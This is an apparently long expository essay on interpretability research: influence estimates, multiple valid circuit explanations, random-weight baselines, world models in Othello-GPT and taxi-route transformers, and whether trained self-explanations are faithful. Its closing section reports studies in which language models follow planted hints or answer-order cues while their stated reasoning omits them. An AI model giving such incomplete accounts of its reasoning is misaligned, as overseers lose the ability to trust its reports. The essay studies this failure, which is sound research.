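In this formula, ∇s is how the score changes with each weight, and ∇L(z) is how the error on z changes with each weight. H is a table of second derivatives here, not the simpler account from the previous formula, and it measures how sharply the total error curves as the weights move. If the error is half the squared difference, ∇L for Ben is (2·1 − 5)·1 = −3, H is 50, and ∇s for the refused applicant is 0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × (−3)/50 = −0.03, which is correct to two decimal places.

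The estimate is less accurate for unusual examples. Another past applicant, Carla, had h1 = 4 and a desired score of 5. The formula predicts that removing her would raise the refused applicant's score by 0.5 × 12/50 = 0.12. Retraining without her gives w = 80/34, or about 2.35, so the true increase is about 0.18. Carla has a much larger effect than Ben, and the formula underestimates that effect by about a third.

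When all the weights can change, H may also have no inverse. In the loan network, doubling the weights and the constant inside h1 and halving the weight on h1 leaves all the scores the same, since 2·max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) equals max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 2). The error doesn't change in this direction, so the formula can't be applied as it stands. One can add a small number to each diagonal entry of H, but this penalises any movement away from the trained weights, so the result is for a slightly different problem. H also has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so anyone who uses the formula on a large network has to approximate it.

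Another approach follows the training itself. In the training step described earlier, an example with h1 = 1 raised the weight on h1 from 1.5 to 1.6. This also raised the refused applicant's score, from 0.75 to 0.8. If training uses one example x_t at each step t, with a step size of η, the score of a new input x after training is approximately

starting score − η · Σ_t e_t K_t(x, x_t)

Here e_t is how the error on x_t changes with the network's output. K_t(x, x_t) multiplies each weight's effect on the score of x by its effect on the score of x_t, and adds up the products. It is large when the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way, so we can read it as a measure of how similar x and x_t are to the network. In the example, counting only the weight on h1, e_t is −1 and K_t is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.05.

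Written this way, the final score is a starting value plus a sum over training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new case. The network itself determines what counts as similar, so the sum gives less support than it seems to for the claim that a fitted network only compares new cases with old ones. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and a debt of £15,000 looks more like the refused applicant than someone with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £10,000 does. In the finished network, h1 is 0 for the poorer applicant, 0.5 for the refused applicant and 3 for the richer one. For the weight on h1, the refused applicant's similarity is therefore 0.5 × 0 = 0 to the poorer applicant and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the richer one. Explaining why the richer applicant is more similar requires saying what h1 computes.

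The sum is also only approximate unless the steps are very small, because a score usually doesn't change in a straight line as the weights move. K_t changes during training because the hidden units do, so the calculation requires the weights from every step, and the sum may have hundreds of thousands of terms. It could help a lender find out whether a batch of faulty records affected the refusal, but it wouldn't replace an account of what the trained network does with an income and a debt.

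### One network, thousands of explanations

A circuit is a part of a network that can do a task without the rest. Researchers often speak of finding "the" circuit for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

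They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to treat its units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found such groups for both algorithms, with 159 different ways to map the algorithms onto the network.

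Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

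Some of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the numbers. In one network for which they list the matching algorithms, one algorithm treats a hidden unit as computing "at least one input is 1", while another treats the same unit as computing "neither input is 1", which is the same information with the labels reversed. Other explanations do disagree, for example about which of two units performs a calculation.

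Redundancy is one cause of such disagreement. Suppose the trained loan network had two units that both computed spare income, and it used the larger value. Either unit alone would produce the right score, so two researchers could each find a perfect circuit and disagree about which unit matters. An explanation that also predicted what happens when someone changes the omitted unit would have to include both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar requirement, that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out.

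They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It may be enough that an explanation predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, although the two describe the world in different terms, because they make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure.

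The dispute affects some claims about a network more than others. Nobody disputes that the loan network computed 0.5, 0 and 1 for the refused applicant. If the applicant asks whether the penalty for high debt lowered the score, a researcher can set h2 to zero, see that nothing changes and answer no, whichever summary of the network they prefer. But someone who claims to have found the algorithm a network uses has to rule out the alternatives, and passing every interchange intervention does not rule them out. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

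### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction depends on a translation between the network and the simpler account. The translation was easy to find in the loan network because one hidden unit carried the relevant quantity. In larger networks the information is usually spread over many units, so researchers use a program to search for a translation. The program converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, swaps some of these between two inputs, and converts the result back into activations. It then adjusts the conversion until the network's outputs match the predictions of the simpler account as closely as possible.

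In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task if the conversion can be arbitrarily complicated and four assumptions hold. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers, that different inputs produce different activation patterns in every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation pattern that leads to it.

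The last two assumptions show why the result holds. If every applicant produces a different pattern, a complicated enough conversion can identify the applicant from the pattern and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap. It can then produce a pattern that makes the network give the same answer. Because the conversion itself computes the answer, the match shows nothing about how the network makes decisions. The proof does not apply to the loan network, which gives some applicants the same pattern, but it can apply to transformers. Nikolaou and colleagues found that transformers almost certainly keep their inputs distinct.

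Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a program finds such conversions. In one task, a network had to say whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items. On networks with random weights, a complicated conversion reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%. In another task, a language model read a sentence about two people and had to name the one who receives something from the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". They compared the models with an algorithm that first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a complicated conversion, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even before training.

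Simpler conversions gave more believable results. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear conversions, which compute each new number as a weighted sum of the activations, the match in the largest model improved roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only after full training. But researchers who use linear conversions assume that the network encodes information linearly, and there is evidence that networks don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues think the choice of conversion has to depend on the case, and admit that they can't formally justify preferring the linear results.

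Testing the conversion on new cases can also expose a false match. When Sutter and colleagues found a conversion using one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy dropped sharply. A conversion that had captured how the model chooses a recipient should have worked for any names. The test does not catch every false match, since other conversions in the same study worked on unseen inputs. Geiger and colleagues also connect the question of which conversions to allow with generalisation and prediction.

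Sutter and colleagues' result is a serious problem for anyone whose only evidence is that some translation exists, but much less of a problem for a researcher who fixes a simple translation in advance. The translation "h1 is at least 1" is too simple to do the computation that the account attributes to the network, and the combination of high debt and h1 = 1 showed that an account using it can fail.

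### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some spots matched by chance because the researchers had tested so many without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

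In one demonstration, researchers gave film reviews to BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. A probe could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. This may be because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing all the differences between them, so a probe can learn to use some of what remains. The random network contains this information, but nothing in the network uses it.

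Méloux and colleagues propose repeating each analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If B is the number of random networks, and k of them give a result at least as good as the trained network's, the test computes

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

This estimates how often a random network would do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network beats all 20.

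They applied the test to probes on trained models. For the film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. No layer passed the test, but the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a different language model, the final layers passed for the locations of places on a map.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because with only 20 comparisons, a single random network that happens to do well is enough to make it fail. The test does show that a probe's success on a trained network can be weak evidence of what training achieved. Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating random networks "a very low bar".

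They therefore also want researchers to specify in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error, and researchers should report how uncertain they are about it. For example, if the questions concern only the loan network's decisions on debts of at most £20,000, the program that calculates a margin and the one that adds £20,000 to the debt both have an error of zero. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking what happens when someone sets h1 to 3, because only the program that calculates a margin has a step that corresponds to h1. Asking about larger debts shows that both are incomplete.

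### Mechanisms without reasons

A network can be explained as a mechanism even if it has no reasons for its decisions. Millière and Buckner mention a mechanical clock, which anyone can open to see how it works. The clock has no reason to show three o'clock, but its gears explain why it does, even when that is the wrong time.

Likewise, correctly explaining how the loan network reached its refusal would not show that the refusal was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network that had memorised its training examples would also have a mechanism. The correct explanation would then be that the network had looked up a stored answer, and the applicant could reasonably object to the decision because of how the network made it.

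## Whether trained networks represent the objects and rules of their domain

A network that has memorised sequences of moves in a board game may choose the same moves as one that tracks the board. Only the second has an object-level representation, a representation of the things, properties and rules of the domain rather than just regularities in the raw data. If a network has such a representation, researchers can explain its moves in terms of the board, as a player would. Otherwise, even a correct account of the mechanism may contain nothing that a player recognises.

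### What would count

To show that a network represents a board, researchers have to decode the board from the network's activations. They also have to show that the network uses what they decoded, and that this still holds in positions unlike those in its training data.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) explains why decoding and use are separate requirements. AI researchers usually call an internal state a representation because of its effect on behaviour, whereas philosophers of science usually mean that parts of a model correspond to parts of the thing it models. Duede argued that scientists had no good reason to assume such a detailed correspondence in neural networks in general, and compared them to highly idealised models, such as one that reproduces how fluids flow by moving points around a grid, although real fluids contain no grid. Duede also held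 that inspecting the weights directly cannot settle the question, which leaves it to theory and experiment.

### Reading a board from activations

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network received each move as one of 60 symbols, without the rules or any information about a board, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

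The network could not have done this by memorising games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of them. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

To look for a board inside the network, they trained probes to tell from its activations whether a given square was empty, black or white. A linear probe computes

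p = softmax(W·x)

where x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights. Researchers fit W to positions whose boards they know. Multiplying W by x gives a score for each of the three answers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27% for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the best layer. The nonlinear result is harder to interpret because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe might compute the board itself. But when Li and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to the random network, it misclassified about 25% of squares, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

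Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for probes trained to detect colours.

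Two invented hidden units show how this can happen. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black if m and t are equal, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "black", while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "white". The midpoint of each pair is (0, 0), so no straight line can separate the two pairs. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, although m and t together determine the colour. A linear probe for ownership works because it needs only m.

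### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

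The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where it reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT could not have seen these boards in training, so this is good evidence that it uses the board in unfamiliar cases too.

Nanda and colleagues made similar edits. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they simply added the probe's weights for "mine" to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Researchers can therefore directly test an explanation such as "the network predicted this move because it represented the disc on E6 as the opponent's".

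The network's representation of the board does not fully explain its predictions. From about halfway through a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may then be enough, because few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the represented board in late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use several methods at once.

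In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples, and that the models had similar features for the board.

### Adding on a circle

Research on a network that learned modular addition shows in detail how a network can carry out a rule. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 is 3 because the count starts again after 12.

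Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a "clock" with 113 positions. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested it on the rest. They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with these identities:

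cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Here w is the angle of one step around the circle. On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210 degrees. Then

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network does not read off this angle directly. It gives every possible answer c a score:

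cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example, 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87. The lead is small, so the network repeats the calculation with other step sizes and adds up the scores. If the clock also uses steps of 150 degrees, 3 scores 1 again, but 2 and 4 each score −0.87. The total for 3 is then 2, and no other answer has a total above 1.

The real network mainly uses five step sizes. Nanda and colleagues found that sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variation in its output scores. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five corresponding frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead. These tests show that the network uses the angles. The method also generalizes, with near-perfect accuracy on the 70% of pairs left out of training.

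Other networks may use a different method for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the architecture or training settings led to different circuits. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a different kind of network, which receives the numbers as images and generates an image of the answer.

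### Look-up tables and heuristics

In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Saba describes arithmetic in neural networks very differently. He imagines two programs that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). The first has explicit rules for addition and multiplication. The second has learned from examples, and Saba compares its memory to a "fuzzy" look-up table that returns the answer to the most similar training example. He concludes that the second program cannot explain its answer or reliably evaluate expressions unlike those it has seen.

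The modular-addition network does not behave like a look-up table that answers new questions using the most similar stored example. Suppose such a table for the clock contains 8 + 6 = 2 but not 8 + 7. It would answer 2, but the correct answer is 3. The table could also look for 7 + 8, but if it contained a random 30% of all pairs, it would find the reversed pair only about 30% of the time. It therefore could not match the network's almost perfect accuracy on new pairs.

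Saba's picture fits the early part of training better. The network answered all its training examples correctly long before it learned to add new pairs of numbers, after about 10,000 rounds. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Training later removed those answers, because it also penalised large weights.

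Saba is right that explicit rules for addition work for all numbers, whereas this network has input symbols only for the numbers from 0 to 112. It has learned a rule for a finite domain, which is less than Saba means by understanding addition but more than a table of similar examples.

Large language models may do ordinary arithmetic in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models use many narrow rules (a "bag of heuristics") instead of one general algorithm. For example, the researchers classify one hidden unit as responding when the result is between 4 and 6. It most strongly favours the answer 5 ("5", "005" or "05"), but also favours apparently unrelated numbers such as 948 and 891.

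Imprecise rules can together produce an exact answer. In a hypothetical network adding 47 and 38, one hidden unit might raise the scores of answers from 80 to 89, and another might raise the scores of answers that end in 5. Only 85 gets both increases, so it scores highest, although neither unit has calculated the sum. The model would make a mistake if its rules for a pair of numbers were missing or contradicted each other.

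The units in a bag of heuristics respond to properties of numbers and not to stored examples, so the model is not using a look-up table. The line between heuristics and an algorithm is not sharp. If a model had units that reliably identified the last digit of every sum and the group of ten the sum falls in, those units would together determine every answer, as an algorithm would. Explanation is harder when the heuristics don't cover every sum. Even if a researcher correctly lists the rules that produced 85, the list may not help to explain or predict the model's answer to the next sum.

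### Variables in language models

In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that abstract reasoning requires operations over variables, such as the x and y of algebra. He says that some networks implement such operations and others have nothing equivalent, and that only the first kind succeeded in his earlier comparisons. He also repeats his 2012 doubt that deep learning would easily acquire abstract ideas like "identical to".

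In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "cat dog cat", "pen cup pen", "sun key". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "sun". If the pattern were ABB, the next word would be "key". The words were chosen at random, so associations between them could not help, yet the model was right 95% of the time.

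The researchers traced this ability to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Early heads compare the words within each example and record each word's role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. Later heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the early heads record a word's role as well as the word itself. They compared prompts such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB), where the last word is the same but has role A in the first and role B in the second. They then copied the activations for the last word from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt. This would have made no difference if the activations recorded only "cat", but it shifted the model's prediction towards the answer required by ABB.

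Saba claims that neural networks can detect only similarity, not identity, and cannot reason with symbolic variables. The early heads do compare words by a numerical measure of similarity, but they pass on a role that any word can have. This counts against Saba's general claim and fits Marcus's view that networks succeed at such tasks by implementing operations over variables. But the task is very simple, and the result does not show that the model also uses variables to reason about the meaning of ordinary sentences.

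Not every network that succeeds at the task uses variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on similar patterns. In some training sets, any word could have either role. In others, half of the words always had role A and the rest always had role B, so a network could find a word's role without comparing it with other words. All the networks were almost perfect on new problems of the kind they had trained on.

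Li and Webb then looked for variables inside the networks. They subtracted the average activation for role A, added the average for role B, and checked whether the answer changed to the one required by the other rule. It changed 98% of the time in networks trained on words that could have either role, but almost never in networks trained on words with fixed roles. When Li and Webb reversed the fixed roles, networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but networks trained on larger vocabularies did well.

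More varied training data generally produced stronger evidence of variables. With 100 words and two rules, the edit changed 5% of answers, but with ten rules it changed 95%. Signs of variables also appeared in plain networks without attention. So whether a statistical fit has parts that work like symbols can depend more on its training data than on its architecture.

### The taxi network and its map

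Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can nearly always produce a legal next step while representing very little of its domain. They imagine a grid with 1,000 rows and seven columns into which players drop discs. A program that picks columns at random represents nothing about the grid, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

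Researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. They reduced the street map to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route listed a starting point, a destination and the directions between them. One network, with 89 million weights, learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another, with 1.5 billion weights, learned from 91 million random routes. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time for this network and 99% of the time for the one trained on random routes.

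Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated equivalent situations alike. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, every legal way to continue one is also a legal way to continue the other. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on random routes scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

The researchers also drew a map from 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. A map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

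The network trained on shortest routes also handled detours poorly. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid, but when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal turn, fewer than 10% were. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of its turns were replaced at random.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reply that a network can produce a faulty route even if its map is accurate, just as a driver with a good map can lose track of where they are on it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the activations of the 1.5-billion-weight network trained on random routes.

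Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these representations. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves. When they changed the activations as if the taxi were at the other intersection, the network chose the correct move from that intersection 93% of the time. It never did so without a change, and did so only 8% of the time with a change to a random intersection. The network also represents streets. When they inserted the pattern for an intersection and then supplied a direction, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets.

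This network makes illegal turns because its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one can become too weak to stand out, especially when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. The taxi was rarely in that situation in training, where routes typically began nine moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of test routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, so many failures remained even with a stronger signal.

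The reply does not show that the network trained on shortest routes has an accurate street map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in it, and changing the taxi's represented position usually failed to produce the right move. Their measure counts intersections and is stricter than the average accuracy of 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported, so both results can be true. The network usually finds the shortest route, but its representations are disordered, and an explanation that credits it with an accurate street map would be false.

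The Othello results also depend on the training data. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello-GPT did well on their tests when trained on random games, but poorly when trained on championship games. Language models showed a similar problem on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, so this score is not evidence about the best current models.

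### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make good predictions without representing the law that governs what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits accurately, but tests of how it extrapolated found little evidence that it relied on the quantities in Newtonian mechanics.

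They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions implied a nonsensical law instead.

This is less surprising than it may seem, because a planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse. Astronomers could describe this shape before Newton explained it, and a network can likewise predict a planet's position from the shape of its path without calculating any force. We might then explain its prediction by saying that it continued an ellipse, but the network would contain no explanation of why planets move in ellipses.

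The extra training is only indirect evidence of what the network computed before, because it tests what the network can easily learn next. Beckmann and colleagues' point that outputs don't determine the mechanism applies here too. Someone who thinks the network represents forces could look for them in its activations, but would also have to show that changing them changes the predicted orbit as Newton's law requires.

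Beckmann and colleagues answer a related criticism. Vafa and colleagues had found that networks tend to group situations that allow the same next moves, which suggests that they learn which moves are allowed without learning the structure behind them. The taxi network trained on random routes also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it has an accurate map too. The grouping even helps the network, because when it confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal.

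### Features that match no human concept

All these experiments begin with concepts people already have, such as discs, angles and intersections. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, asks in Communications of the ACM why anyone expects to find such concepts in a network, and she considers the search for meaningful units misguided. People might say they recognise a dog by its wet nose, ears and fur, but they may rely on its gait or the tilt of its head, and a network may use still other features. Hill adds that earlier societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find hidden units for those.

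An unfamiliar feature can still be understandable to people. Researchers first looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT and later found that it distinguished "mine" from "yours". Mathematicians can follow the method of adding hours with cosines, though few people add that way. Drivers have no everyday word for "intersections where one can turn only north or east", but they understand the description. In all three cases, researchers had to find the right concept before they could explain what the network was doing.

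Some features may be too complicated for any short description. Suppose a hidden unit in a lender's network responds to an irregular combination of 40 facts about an applicant. A researcher could still change the unit's activation and show that it caused the network to refuse the loan, but could not tell the applicant what fact about borrowers the unit represents, if any.

Probes are also of limited help here, because researchers can train one only for a property they can label. They could check Othello-GPT against the true board and the taxi network against a street map. But a network that predicts a disease from scans might use a biological property that medicine has not yet discovered, or an accidental feature of the scanners. In either case, the hidden unit that responds to it would have no familiar name. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to study patients and scanners as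 well as the network.

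## Whether a network trained to give explanations reports its own computation

Explaining a network from the outside, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, takes expert work and may end with a feature that nobody can name. Having the network explain itself takes much less work, because it can learn to output reasons the same way it learns to output decisions. But this training does not by itself make the reasons true of the network's computation.

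### Decisions and reasons as one label

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, treat explaining as classification even more literally than Churchland did. Ordinary training data pair the features of each case, X, with a decision, Y. TED, which stands for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, adds an expert's reason for each decision, E. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Merge each decision and its reason into a single label, YE. Refusal for low salary and refusal for high debt become two separate labels.
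2. Train any classifier to predict YE from X.
3. Split each predicted label back into a decision and a reason.

Hind and colleagues compare this to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor goes through past applications and says which to reject and why.

They tested the method on tic-tac-toe. They labelled each of 4,520 positions with a preferred move and a reason, using the first of four rules that applied: win, block the opponent, create a threat, or take an empty square. With nine squares and four reasons, there were 36 possible labels. A network with 200 hidden units learned from 90% of the positions. On the rest, it chose the preferred move 97.4% of the time and gave the correct reason 96.3% of the time. A network trained without reasons chose the preferred move 96.5% of the time.

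Their other test used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, with records of who had repaid on time. The data contained no reasons, so the researchers took two rules that predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, changed the records that didn't fit them, and derived eight reasons from the rules' conditions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted the reason correctly 99.4% of the time and the outcome 99.6% of the time. The classifier had learned to reproduce two rules, which is easier than predicting what borrowers do, and Hind and colleagues acknowledge that generating the data this way may have made the accuracies artificially high.

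Codella, Hind and colleagues extended the approach to predicting the smell of chemicals and diagnosing skin cancer in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019). They found that learning to give reasons sometimes improved the network's predictions. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) added a method for training data in which some reasons are missing.

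TED has practical advantages for a lender. Its reasons are in words that loan officers chose, so applicants are likely to understand them. Every reason also comes from a fixed list, so an auditor can read all the grounds on which the system refuses loans.

### An apt reason and the actual cause

Other researchers had already trained networks on people's descriptions. Hendricks and colleagues (2016) used image captions to train a system to write new captions that both describe an image and distinguish it from images of other kinds. The researchers behind the Frogger commentary called their method "rationalization" and, as Grimsley reports, accepted that it sacrificed accuracy for speed.

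The commentary is flawed because the network that produced it learned to generate what a human player would say in a similar situation, and was not rewarded for describing how the game-playing network chose its move. Grimsley makes a broader objection, that explaining one black box with another only increases the number of things that need explaining. This goes too far, because a report can be true and useful even if nobody knows how its source produced it.

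In TED, a single network outputs both the decision and the reason, but the reason may still not describe how the network reached the decision. Suppose the tic-tac-toe network has memorised that the label for a certain position is "bottom left, block", and never checks whether the opponent has two in a row. "Block" is then a good reason for the move, but it isn't how the network chose it. The 96.3% accuracy measures agreement with the four rules that produced the labels, so it can't show whether this has happened. Hind and colleagues say they want to replicate the reasoning of a human user, not to probe the reasoning of the model.

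A lender could train for faithfulness by choosing labels that match the network's computation. The applicant with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £30,000 has a score of 1 in the loan network and is refused. Setting h2 to zero raises the score to 2, which is an approval, so "penalty for high debt" is a true reason for this refusal. The penalty played no part in the refusal of the applicant with a debt of £15,000, so that applicant's label must not mention it. An output trained on such labels would have to track the network's computation to predict them well, whereas one trained on loan officers' reasons would not.

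### Cues missing from the stated reasoning

Language models learn to explain mostly from text that people wrote. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, seeing whether it does, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models tended to choose the first option, and their stated reasoning did not mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints about the answer in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in such tests the models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

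In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added lines such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, which they chose so that the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half of the time. They then asked the model whether its answer would be different without the hint, and it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. The model correctly named the answer it gave without the hint 96.4% of the time when the hint had made no difference, but only 10.3% of the time when the hint had changed the answer.

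An explanation that leaves out a hint can mislead even if everything it says is true. A model might choose an answer about photosynthesis because of a hint and then justify it with sound biology. Someone who reads only the biology will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

### Adding 36 and 59

Another way to check a self-explanation is to compare it with an outside explanation of the same answer. Researchers did this for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how its internal features activate one another. Features are patterns of activation that respond to particular properties.

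When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum and gets something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a "6 plus 9" feature activates an "ends in 5" feature. Together they give 95. The researchers also tested the "6 plus 9" feature in a journal citation where the model had to supply a year. When they replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit.

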